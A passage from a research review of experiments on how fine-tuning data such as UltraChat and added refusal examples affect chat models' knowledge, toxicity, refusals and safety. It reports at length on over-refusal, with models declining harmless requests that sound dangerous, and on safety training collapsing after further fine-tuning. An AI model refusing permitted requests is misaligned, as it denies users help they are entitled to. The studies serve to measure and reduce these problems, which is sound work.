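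Tone changed fastest and reached its limit at 20 million tokens. By 150 million, the students were almost as similar to ChatGPT in these respects as ChatGPT was to itself.

The students' knowledge did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, the 7B model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13B model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students also did no better than their base models on tests of academic subjects and programming. In one example, ChatGPT gave a mostly correct answer when asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. The best student copied the layout of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the content was completely wrong.

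Training on a narrower corpus worked much better. The group had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on these raised the scores to 22 for the 7B model and 27 for the 13B model. This closed about a third of the gap with ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger one. Since 6,000 examples can hardly have included the answers to most of the test questions, the models probably knew many of the answers already and learned how to produce them.

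The drop after training on the broad corpus may reflect how the models phrased their answers rather than a loss of knowledge. Natural Questions gives credit only when the answer matches the reference exactly, so a correct answer inside a chatty paragraph may score nothing. The gains from the narrow corpus may also reflect phrasing, since that corpus taught the models to answer in just a few words. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. They think fine-tuning mostly helps a model extract what it already knows, and that imitating a better-informed teacher could train it to guess.

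The students' text became less toxic as the training data grew, which was a safety improvement. Gudibande and colleagues measured this with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of opening phrases that can lead a model into offensive language. They think the students had learned to avoid such language, as ChatGPT does. They plotted the scores but did not give the numbers. They also reported no test with harmful requests, so the result does not show whether the students would refuse to explain, for example, how to break into a house.

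### Twelve datasets on the same base

Gudibande and colleagues varied the amount of data more than its source. Wang and colleagues mainly varied the source, fine-tuning LLaMA separately on 12 instruction datasets. The table gives the 13B results for four of those datasets and for the untuned model.

| Training data | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples | Toxic output on ToxiGen | TruthfulQA |
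|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 42.3 | 46.4 | 82.6% | 26.2% |
| Alpaca | 21.9% | 45.0 | 46.9 | 58.1% | 39.8% |
| Baize | 21.9% | 43.7 | 41.6 | 41.2% | 43.9% |
| OpenAssistant | 58.1% | 43.3 | 36.7 | 5.2% | 48.6% |
| ShareGPT | 70.5% | 49.3 | 47.7 | 2.5% | 60.0% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, and the group ran it both with and without five solved examples in the prompt. ToxiGen uses prompts meant to elicit hateful text about 14 groups of people, and a classifier measures how often the model produces it. For TruthfulQA, the models wrote their own answers, and the score is the share of answers that two more classifiers labeled both true and informative. The untuned model's 26.2% is from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 23.6%, apparently because it swaps the scores of the 7B and 13B models.

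The two MMLU columns are a fairly direct test of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Without examples, training on ShareGPT raised the score by 7.0 points. With five examples, which show an untuned model the answer format, the gain shrank to 1.3 points. Most of the apparent gain in knowledge therefore probably came from learning how to take the test. With five examples, the Baize and OpenAssistant models scored 4.8 and 9.7 points below the untuned model. At 7B, the gain from ShareGPT was larger, 13.0 points without examples and 5.7 with them, so format may not explain all of it.

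Gudibande and colleagues also used five examples when they found no improvement on MMLU. The small gain at 13B is close to their result, but the gain at 7B isn't. They reported a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, of 0.002, while Wang and colleagues used 0.00002 for the same models. Unless the higher figure is a misprint, steps a hundred times larger could have damaged some of the models' existing knowledge.

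The corpora differed much more in their effect on toxic output. Baize and ShareGPT both consist largely or entirely of answers by chat models, yet the Baize model produced toxic text 16 times as often as the ShareGPT model. At 7B, training on Baize lowered the rate only from 85.4% to 77.2%. UltraChat was not among the 12 datasets, but Baize, which also has simulated users, is the closest to it in design. The Baize result might suggest that simulated users make too few difficult requests for a model trained on these conversations to learn to avoid toxic output.

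GPT4-Alpaca, another of the 12 datasets, weakens that explanation. It pairs Alpaca's model-written instructions with answers by GPT-4, so the two datasets differ mainly in which model wrote the answers. Switching to GPT-4's answers cut the toxic output of the 13B model from 58.1% to 1.2% and raised its TruthfulQA score from 39.8% to 56.7%. MMLU rose by only 1.9 points without examples in the prompt and 0.2 with them. A model can evidently learn to avoid toxic text from another model's careful answers, even when no real users wrote the instructions.

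The new answers were also longer, averaging 162 tokens compared with 65 for the old ones and 53 for Baize's. Length could therefore matter as well as the teacher's caution. UltraChat's users are simulated, as Baize's are, but its dialogues are much longer, so it isn't clear which of these datasets it would resemble in such a test.

ChatGPT wrote toxic text for 27.7% of the ToxiGen prompts, far more often than the ShareGPT model. Wang and colleagues suspect that their student models overfitted to refusals and declined anything moderately toxic. If so, the models might also refuse harmless requests, but the group did not test for this. The base model received the bare prompts, while the fine-tuned models received them inside a chat template. Comparisons among the fine-tuned models are therefore less confounded than comparisons with the base model.

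The TruthfulQA gains are partly due to caution too. At 7B, training on ShareGPT raised true answers from 26.4% to 68.5%, but answers that were both true and informative rose only from 23.6% to 45.3%. About half of the improvement in truthfulness therefore came from uninformative answers, which the test counts as true. These may include both honest abstentions and evasions of questions the model could have answered, which the scores don't distinguish.

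### When the judge prefers the worse answer

AlpacaEval ranks the 12 datasets very differently from the benchmarks. FLAN V2, a collection of conventional language tasks with short answers, gave the best MMLU score of any single dataset (50.6 with no examples in the prompt) and the lowest AlpacaEval win rate (3.2%). Across the datasets, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. ShareGPT's lead on AlpacaEval is therefore weak evidence that it produced a more capable model, although that model also did well on several benchmarks.

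Raghavendra and colleagues found a more extreme case with their two Llama 3 models. They gave GPT-4o both models' answers to the GSM8K problems, using the judging prompt from *LIMA*. GPT-4o chose the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24% of the time, though the maths-trained model was right three times as often. GPT-4o did better on the multi-step factual questions, where it chose the more accurate model's answer 57% of the time and the other model's 20% of the time.

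Human judges can make the same mistake. Gudibande and colleagues think their crowd workers fell for confident, well-organised answers that they lacked the expertise or time to check. Wang and colleagues used 18 researchers and students, and asked them to decide separately whether each answer was acceptable. By this measure, a 65B model trained on human-written data beat a 7B model trained on a mixture that included answers from OpenAI's models, although GPT-4 had ranked the 7B model higher. Preference scores like those of UltraLLaMA and Zephyr are good evidence that a model's style has changed successfully, but they can easily hide mistakes.

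### Learning from answers without questions

If base models already understand requests, they might learn to act as assistants without training on any requests. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tested this with a method called Response Tuning. The researchers removed the user's side from three datasets and trained base models on the answers alone, each after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. At test time, they gave the models user requests for the first time.

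Human raters judged the models' answers to 805 varied instructions. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on responses alone, they found 97% of its answers acceptable with Alpaca (in a version rewritten by GPT-4) and 87% with Dolly or LIMA. Ordinary training on questions and answers gave 99% for Alpaca, 96% for Dolly and 93% for LIMA, compared with about 5% for the untuned model. Even a model trained on 1,000 passages from news articles, which GPT-4o had reworded in a friendly tone, could explain how bees make honey, though its answers were less helpful than those of the other models.

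This strongly supports the claim that fine-tuning mostly sets the form of the answer. One weakness is that the question can often be inferred from the answer. For example, if a reply begins by explaining how to care for a wooden table, the user's request is fairly clear, so the training data still contains some of the link between requests and replies.

An and colleagues then tested refusals by mixing 100, 200 or 500 of them into 1,000 ordinary responses, again leaving out the requests. Each refusal gave a reason, for example that the assistant couldn't explain how to commit a crime. The table shows the average refusal rate on four sets of unsafe requests for models trained on LIMA, with and without the 500 refusals.

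| Base model | Questions and answers, no refusals added | Questions and answers, 500 added | Answers only, no refusals added | Answers only, 500 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 77% | 38% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41% | 80% | 24% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 25% | 69% | 24% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 69% | 24% | 35% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B learned to refuse most unsafe requests without being trained on any. They must have matched the reasons in the training refusals to later requests, which requires some earlier ability to recognize harm. An and colleagues overstate the other two models' results when they describe the refusal rates as approaching those from ordinary training. Mistral's refusal rate with answers alone was 60% after training on 100 refusals but 41% after 500, so chance may have strongly affected some of these results.

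The method also increased over-refusal in some models. When Llama was trained on answers alone, adding 500 refusals raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 12% to 29%. When the training data included the questions, the rate rose from 6% to 13%. Seeing the requests apparently helps a model learn which ones not to refuse, even if it can learn to refuse without them.

These results suggest that a small number of refusals in UltraChat could have a large effect if they give reasons and the base model is capable enough. But the 500 refusals were a third of the 1,500 responses. The share in UltraChat is probably far smaller, and few of its refusals are likely to concern dangerous requests.

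### Newer base models

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest modern equivalent of the 12-dataset comparison, and theirs includes UltraChat. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, they trained 12 base models on ten datasets, usually with 1,000 examples from each. UltraChat and Alpaca improved most benchmark scores fairly consistently. LIMA improved them less, so its careful selection gave no visible advantage over random samples of the same size. FLAN made most scores worse.

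They also compared the probabilities each model gave to the same texts. Models from the same family gave similar probabilities whichever corpus they were trained on, and increasing the data from 1,000 to 20,000 examples changed those probabilities only slightly. Both findings fit the superficial alignment hypothesis. However, the base models, such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, date from before 2025, and the benchmarks included no harmful requests. If 1% of UltraChat dialogues contained a refusal, a sample of 1,000 would include only about ten.

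The best evidence on base models from 2025 comes from Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who found that a small amount of information can greatly improve performance on mathematics, translation and instruction-following. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) reports a related result for OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on GSM8K. With two attempts at each problem, the model solved 35.0% of them after reinforcement learning alone. It solved 69.3% when it was first fine-tuned on eight three-line examples with the right layout and wrong arithmetic, compared with 60.7% after fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions.

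So the fine-tuning seems to have contributed layout, and the reinforcement learning the reasoning. But among models that had only the fine-tuning, average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8% as the share of corrupted solutions in the training examples rose to 100%. An UltraChat model that stops after SFT has no reinforcement learning to repair the harm from its teacher's errors, so those errors could matter much more for it.

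Neither study used a chat corpus. No published study seems to have repeated the experiments by Gudibande and colleagues or Wang and colleagues with base models from 2025 or 2026, so their figures for style, facts and toxicity remain untested on current models.

A repeat with a newer base model would also be harder to interpret. Meta released LLaMA within three months of ChatGPT's launch, so its pretraining text could have contained almost none of ChatGPT's answers. Newer base models were trained on web pages full of chatbot text, including refusals and reminders that the writer is an AI language model. If such a model refuses a harmful request after training on UltraChat, it may have learned to refuse from either UltraChat or those web pages. Harada and colleagues found that fine-tuning works better on text to which the base model already assigns high probability, so earlier exposure to chatbot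 text could also make a chat corpus look more effective than it would have been in 2023.

The problem is most serious for Response Tuning. Its models may have learned to understand requests from people's questions and answers online, or from the many chatbot conversations they had already seen. An and colleagues point out that their untuned models rarely gave acceptable answers, which shows that the models didn't behave like assistants by default. But the models could still have learned the behaviour before tuning and needed only a little tuning to show it.

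They also repeated the experiment on OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public and contains no text with the special markers of their chat template. After training on answers alone, the model refused 68% of the requests in AdvBench, compared with 97% after ordinary training. The refusals can't have come from pretraining conversations in that format, but they could have come from ChatGPT answers that somebody pasted into a forum or a blog. A stricter test would use a base model whose pretraining text all dates from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

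The confound affects comparisons between corpora less, because every copy of a base model was pretrained on the same text. If ShareGPT and Baize gave different results on a 2026 model, the difference would still come from the fine-tuning. But it could well be smaller than it was on LLaMA if the base model had already learned from the web much of what it would learn from the better corpus.

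## Experiments that add or remove refusals in the training data

A chat model may have learned to refuse help with a burglary from its pretraining text, from refusals that the teacher model happened to generate, or from safety examples that developers added. These sources are hard to tell apart in a finished model. Experiments can separate them by testing the base model first and then changing only the refusals in the training data.

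### Refusals before any fine-tuning

Base models already refuse some harmful requests. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three of them harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset. Llama-3-8B refused 48%, Qwen-2.5-7B 35%, and Mistral-7B-v0.1 (Zephyr's base model) only 16%.

The group also reports a HarmBench result for the untuned Mistral, which the tests of Zephyr lacked. The untuned model gave harmful answers to 42% of requests, compared with 32% for the public SFT model that was probably trained only on UltraChat. Fine-tuning generally makes a model better at answering, so the lower rate suggests that the UltraChat model declines more often than its base. The comparison is rough, because the two judges may have had different standards and the request sets seem to differ. The percentages are consistent with 159 requests for the base model and 400 for the fine-tuned one.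 Even with identical judges, the gap is only about two standard errors.

The rates also depend on the prompt. A base model needs a cue that the text is a conversation, such as plain user and assistant labels. In informal tests with such labels, the base model Pythia 12B refused about 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, although many of these replies were along the lines of "I don't understand" or "I don't know how". Von Recum and colleagues call these "cannot" refusals. They keep the harmful response rate down but don't show that the model detected harm.

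Newer base models may refuse partly because their pretraining data includes chatbot text from the web or, in Qwen's case, instruction data that the developers added deliberately. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia and the original LLaMA were pretrained on text that predates ChatGPT, and LLaMA 7B still refused about half of 100 harmful requests in similar tests. These older models could have learned to refuse from people, who were already refusing things online before 2022. LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while newer base models often write the polite, moralising refusals familiar from chatbots, so chatbot text probably changed the style of base models' refusals, and perhaps their frequency.

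Base models can refuse harmful requests without any fine-tuning if the prompt includes a few examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) put five example exchanges into the prompts of two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Two of the examples showed an assistant handling a harmful request safely. The models then complied with at most 6% of AdvBench's harmful requests. When those two examples were ordinary refusals with explanations, the models also failed to properly answer about half of the XSTest requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, so they were evidently poor at choosing when to refuse.

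### A few hundred safety examples

The best-known experiment on adding refusals comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset in which hired workers had tried to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 to turn the questions into instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide, and to write safe responses, most of them refusals. They then reviewed the responses by hand.

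They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 random examples from Alpaca, with 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of the safety examples mixed in. They repeated the experiment on LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B and found similar patterns.

The researchers read a helpfulness-only model's responses to 50 malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. Adding 100 safety examples to the training data began to reduce harm, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The paper summarizes the amount needed as 3% safety examples, or a few hundred.

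Most of the evidence for this improvement comes from automatic scores rather than harmful response rates. One scoring model, which rated harm from 0 to 4, gave the model with 500 safety examples an average of 1.22 on malicious instructions. That scoring model tended to rate ordinary helpful text as harmful because its training data contained only attempts to provoke harm. But OpenAI's moderation tool showed the same downward trend, and so did a test in which two of the researchers compared responses blind.

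Adding safety examples had little effect on the model's general ability. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the score was 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 30.17% to 33.00%, which is within the noise for 300 prompts.

Adding safety examples also led to over-refusal. The model trained with 2,000 of them wrongly declined more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training mix had too few harmless examples with dangerous-sounding words. The model probably learned to associate words like "shoot" and "kill" with refusals.

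The form of the request also mattered. Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions were more likely to obey harmful instructions than those whose examples were phrased as instructions. Even the model trained without safety examples replied safely when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for the same claim when told to. A test made up only of opinion questions could easily make an unsafe model look safe.

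Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, repeated the experiment by fine-tuning newer base models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 safe responses written by GPT-4o. Across five sets of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 5%, Llama-3-8B to 7% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B to 28%. So the method also works on base models from 2024, though apparently less well on small ones. The models still over-refused, declining 21% to 34% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

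### Share or count

At 3%, a corpus of 200,000 dialogues would need 6,000 safety examples, but 500 (about 0.25%) might be enough if the absolute number matters rather than the proportion. The difference matters both for the work of writing examples and for how much effect the stray refusals in UltraChat could have.

Bianchi and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of the number of safety examples from the effect of their share of the mix, because they always used 20,000 general examples, so both rose together. They found that 500 safety examples worked when they made up 2.4% of the mix.

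It is unclear whether the number of safety examples matters more than their share of the training data. Bianchi and colleagues updated the model on batches of 128 examples. At a share of 3%, an average batch contains about four safety examples. With 500 safety examples in a corpus of 200,000, only about one batch in four contains any. The model may still learn as much from the 500 examples if the batches in between have no effect on refusals. But if ordinary dialogues teach the model to answer whatever it is asked, they could undo what the safety examples taught, and the share would matter more.

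A 3% share of refusals might have less influence in UltraChat than it had in Alpaca, because SFT adds up the loss over tokens and UltraChat's dialogues are much longer. Alpaca's answers average 65 tokens, about as long as a typical refusal, whereas a whole UltraChat dialogue averages 1,467. If the 200k subset has dialogues of that length, 6,000 refusals of 65 tokens would make up 3% of the examples but only about 0.13% of the tokens.

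Comparing over-refusal across experiments provides weak evidence that the share of refusals in the training data matters. The table shows how often fine-tuned models refused harmless XSTest prompts when their training included ordinary refusals.

| Experiment | Safety examples | Share of training examples | Harmless prompts declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1,000 | 4.8% | 21% to 34% |
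| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,000 | 9.1% | More than 50% |
| Kim and Kim | 256 | 20% | 51% to 61% |

Over-refusal rises with the share of safety examples in the training data but not with their number, since the experiment with the fewest had the highest rates. But the experiments used different base models and scoring rules, and Kim and Kim also counted partly evasive answers as refusals. An and colleagues' results don't fit the pattern. Refusals made up a third of their training examples, yet their Llama model refused only 13% of harmless requests after ordinary training.

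Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tested this more directly in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. They gave a small Brazilian-Portuguese model a second round of SFT devoted to safety and varied the share of general examples from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal didn't fall steadily as that share rose, and the curve bent at 40% to 50%. So the balance of the mix matters, but at least 40% of every mix was safety data, far more than people would likely add to UltraChat. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the final model's safety rate was 94.1%. Three earlier attempts to make this family of models refuse through DPO had failed.

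Developers who build such mixtures often still make safety data a fixed share of the total. *FalseReject* (2025), for example, describes a 90:10 ratio of general to safety data, with 12,000 and 1,300 examples. To test whether the share or the number of safety examples matters more for UltraChat, someone could keep 500 safety examples constant and increase the general dialogues from 20,000 to 200,000. If harmful answers stayed rare, the number of safety examples would be a better guide than their share.

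### The wording of a refusal

A typical refusal opens with a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim tested which part causes over-refusal. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues, rewriting the safe responses in several ways while keeping the requests the same.

In the table, the paired figures for harmful requests come from the AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct test sets, and those for harmless requests that sound dangerous come from XSTest and OKTest.

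| Safe responses in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests fulfilled | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless requests not properly answered | Mistral 7B v0.3: harmful requests fulfilled | Mistral 7B v0.3: harmless requests not properly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase only | 3%, 2% | 52%, 56% | 5%, 1% | 44%, 47% |
| Stock phrase, then explanation | 2%, 2% | 61%, 59% | 1%, 0% | 51%, 45% |
| Explanation only | 2%, 6% | 29%, 40% | 4%, 6% | 25%, 23% |
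| Explanation that names the requested act | 4%, 5% | 20%, 28% | 6%, 8% | 17%, 15% |

Training on explanations alone, without the stock refusal phrase, cut over-refusal by between a third and a half but led to a few more harmful answers. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on full refusals apologised and said it couldn't explain anything that might cause harm, while the model trained on explanations alone gave instructions.

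The phrase doesn't need to express a refusal. When Kim and Kim opened every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", Llama failed to answer 56% of the harmless XSTest prompts properly, compared with 29% without it. A fixed opening seems to let the model take a shortcut and predict how the response should start from a few alarming words in the request. Using fifteen different wordings of the refusal phrase reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

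In another test, Kim and Kim added the stock phrase only to responses about one alarming word, or about 51 of the 256 examples. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. They say that other topics were largely unaffected, but the effect did spread to harmless questions about money. The share of those answered fell from 60% to 42% when the chosen word was "shoot" or "kill".

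On the harder requests in HarmBench, the wording of the refusals made less difference to safety. The Llama models fulfilled 25% to 31% of these requests, and the Mistral models 20% to 32%. The Mistral model trained only on stock phrases fulfilled 32% of HarmBench requests and 5% of AdvBench requests, close to the public UltraChat model's 32% and 6%. The two results come from different versions of Mistral and different judges, so the match is partly luck, but training on UltraChat may have made the model about as cautious as training on 256 curt refusals would.

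If so, the refusals in UltraChat are probably the less useful kind, because ChatGPT's refusals in 2023 often opened with "As an AI language model", and repeated phrases like this encouraged over-refusal in these tests.

### Keeping harmless requests out of it

Lu and colleagues offer an explanation of why harmless requests get caught up in safety training. When a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt $x$, the chance that it refuses another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to how similar the model finds the two:

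$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

$K$ measures how much a training step on $x$ changes the model's output for $x'$. $K$ between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound like them was high before safety training and stayed high throughout. Training that raised refusals of "How do I kill my neighbour?" would therefore also raise refusals of "How do I kill a Python process?"

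One remedy is to add harmless examples of this kind with normal answers. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports that, among the mixtures tried, 1,200 examples of each kind gave the best balance. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the remedy raised Qwen2.5-7B's answer rate on harmless OR-Bench prompts from 34% to 53%, but Llama-3-8B's rate stayed at 59%.

The paper's own method first trains the model to represent harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes differently, then trains it on the usual safety examples. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the OR-Bench prompts and Llama-3-8B answered 85%. Unsafe responses rose only from 5% to 6% for Qwen and from 7% to 9% for Llama. The method also lowered Llama's accuracy on one science test from 45% to 39%.

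Over-refusal rates also depend heavily on the test. Before the extra step, the same Qwen model refused 66% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 13% of those in OKTest.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, changed the training objective instead of the examples. Ordinary SFT minimises an average loss, so a model can do well on easy harmful requests and still answer a few difficult ones. They set a separate requirement for every request:

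$$\pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x_u) \geq \varepsilon_U \ \text{ for each unsafe } x_u, \qquad \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x_h) \leq \varepsilon_H \ \text{ for each harmless } x_h$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability of refusing, $\varepsilon_U$ is the lowest acceptable value for an unsafe request, and $\varepsilon_H$ is the highest for a harmless one. Within these limits, training keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe version of itself. Each example has its own weight, which rises while the model violates the limit for that example.

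They tested this on a LLaMA 7B model already fine-tuned on 1,000 long Alpaca answers, using safety data from BeaverTails. The model refused all the unsafe prompts in a held-out set, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell by 5%. When the requirements applied only on average, the same refusal rate came with a 9% drop. On a second set of unsafe prompts, a classifier judged 4% of the first model's responses harmful, compared with 22% for the stricter of two models with average requirements, though the stricter model's results varied widely between runs. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, so the 5% drop is at best an indirect measure of over-refusal and little evidence of how the model handles questions that only sound dangerous.

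### Teaching safety during pretraining

If base models pick up refusals from their pretraining text, developers could add better ones to that text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset of conversations based on the most harmful web pages, in which an assistant declines a user's harmful request and explains why.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They began adding RefuseWeb and rewritten versions of other harmful pages at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, they trained each model only on safe text. With ordinary text generation, the base models that got the safety material after 20% or 60% were the safest. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, possibly because a model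 never trained on text about harm doesn't learn to recognise it.

Models that were trained on the safety material earlier answered more harmless Alpaca requests, so the material didn't seem to cause over-refusal. Average scores on seven ability tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that had the safety material from the start scored highest.

Sam and colleagues turned these base models into assistants by fine-tuning them on the 200k subset of UltraChat together with two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. They describe this combination as standard practice, which suggests that researchers who want a safe assistant don't rely on UltraChat to supply the refusals.

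In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a short verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every passage of the pretraining text, and did the same in the fine-tuning data. Their models also had 1.7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on a mixture that included the same two safety datasets, the models complied with almost no direct harmful requests, whether or not they had seen verdicts in pretraining, so dedicated safety examples were enough for plain requests.

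The model caught 91% of unsafe responses when verdicts appeared in both pretraining and fine-tuning, compared with 80% when they appeared only in fine-tuning. False alarms rose from about 2% to 5% of the responses it flagged, which could mean slightly more over-refusal. The benefits were larger when attackers manipulated the prompt or the start of the reply, or fine-tuned the model again.

Li and colleagues also tested removing harmful text in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Models had to answer ordinary medical questions but refuse to name a drug that would cause a given injury. Deleting every sentence that directly answered such a question wasn't enough, because the model could work out the answer from descriptions of side effects. When an attacker supplied the first word of the reply, the model still gave a harmful answer 31% of the time. Deleting every mention of an injury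 brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. With the verdicts, the model gave harmful answers 8% of the time and kept its accuracy at 75%.

### Chat corpora without refusals

Some developers filter refusals out of a chat corpus to make a model more compliant. No controlled study seems to have compared the same corpus with and without its refusals, so the best evidence comes from comparing corpora that also differ in other ways.

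Bianchi and colleagues compared their LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, which is largely free of refusals, with Guanaco, a LLaMA model trained on part of OpenAssistant. On 50 malicious instructions, the Alpaca model gave 44 unsafe responses and Guanaco gave 24. They concluded that OpenAssistant contains some refusals and that these help, although Guanaco still suggested ways to plan a terrorist attack.

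Part of the difference may come from the prompt. Guanaco's prompt described it as an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", almost the same words that led the untuned Pythia to refuse everything. The Alpaca model's prompt only instructed it to write a response that completed the request.

The Alpaca result also suggests that training without refusals can make a model stop refusing requests it previously refused. The untuned LLaMA 7B refused about half of the harmful requests in the informal tests, but after training on Alpaca, 88% of its responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. The requests and prompts differed, so the size of the drop in refusals is uncertain, but a drop is plausible because training on twenty thousand examples in which the assistant always complies makes refusal unlikely.

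The effect of filtering should therefore depend on how many refusals a corpus contains. Filtering them out of the LMSYS logs, where they are common, would remove much of what a student model could learn about refusing. UltraChat probably has few refusals of dangerous requests, so filtering it would change less.

Filtering would probably reduce over-refusal as well. In a blind comparison, Bianchi and colleagues often preferred the Alpaca-only model's answers to harmless XSTest prompts, because the safety-trained models tended to refuse those prompts. The loss of safety also seems fairly easy to offset, at least for direct requests, since a few hundred safety examples made the Alpaca model much safer.

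## Experiments that fine-tune a model that already refuses

The experiments on refusals described so far began with a base model, which refuses erratically. Many developers instead start with an aligned model, a released chat model already trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tune it on their own data. A base model may learn some restraint from the teacher's text in a harmless corpus, but fine-tuning an aligned model on the same corpus can make it less restrained. If the new data contains no refusals, nothing in the SFT loss preserves the model's existing tendency to refuse as the weights change.

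*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) started this line of work by reporting that fine-tuning on harmless datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly can weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat.

### One dataset, two starting points

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on 52,000 dialogues from UltraChat's 200k subset, either alone or mixed with about 7,700 harmful requests that Llama 2's chat model had answered. They then trained both versions on Alpaca. The table shows the harmful response rates on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies.

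| Base model | UltraChat only | The same, then Alpaca | UltraChat and safety data | The same, then Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63% | 55% | 3% | 32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 71% | 50% | 9% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 76% | 21% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61% | 78% | 8% | 63% |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca made the two Llama models without safety training somewhat safer and undid much of the safety training in the two Llama models that had it. The Gemma models became less safe whether or not they had safety training. Some of the improvement in Llama 2 7B may just reflect a loss of quality, since its MT-Bench score fell from 6.93 to 5.75 and a worse answer is less likely to be harmful. Whether safety improves also depends on the dataset, as fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of chat messages with summaries, raised the 13B model's rate of harmful answers from 71% to 85%.

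The models in the "UltraChat only" column gave harmful answers to 61% to 71% of the requests, about twice the 32% that the public UltraChat model based on Mistral gave on HarmBench. The two tests used different requests and judges. Hsiung and colleagues report no results for the untuned base models, so these models may have learned a little restraint from ChatGPT's text in UltraChat, but not nearly enough to prevent harmful answers to most of the requests.

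### Aligned models trained on UltraChat

The most direct test is *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, in which Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) trained chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on about 20,800 UltraChat dialogues (a tenth of the 200k subset) or the same number of UltraFeedback examples. Before this training, Llama, Gemma and Qwen responded safely to between 84% and 94% of HEx-PHI's requests. Mistral, whose developers describe no safety training, did so for 55%.

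The group used four low-compute training methods that leave the model's original weights frozen. LoRA and IA³ add a small number of new weights inside the model. Prompt tuning and P-tuning train a string of artificial tokens that goes in front of every prompt.

Across 235 fine-tuned models, the share of safe responses fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant. The choice between UltraChat and UltraFeedback made no consistent difference. The training method mattered more. LoRA and IA³ mostly preserved safety or improved it slightly, while the two prompt-based methods tended to reduce it. Llama hardly changed, and only Gemma had a significant average decline. The average also doesn't show the declines in particular kinds of harm, which were steepest for fraud, adult content and child abuse. The last two had been among the safest categories before training.

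This is only partly reassuring about UltraChat. Only one of the six training settings used it, for a single epoch, and the other five used UltraFeedback. LoRA with the small matrices chosen here also changes a model much less than the full fine-tuning that produced Zephyr. The group excluded 29 models that had crashed or could no longer hold a conversation, which is sensible but might have left out some of the worst cases.

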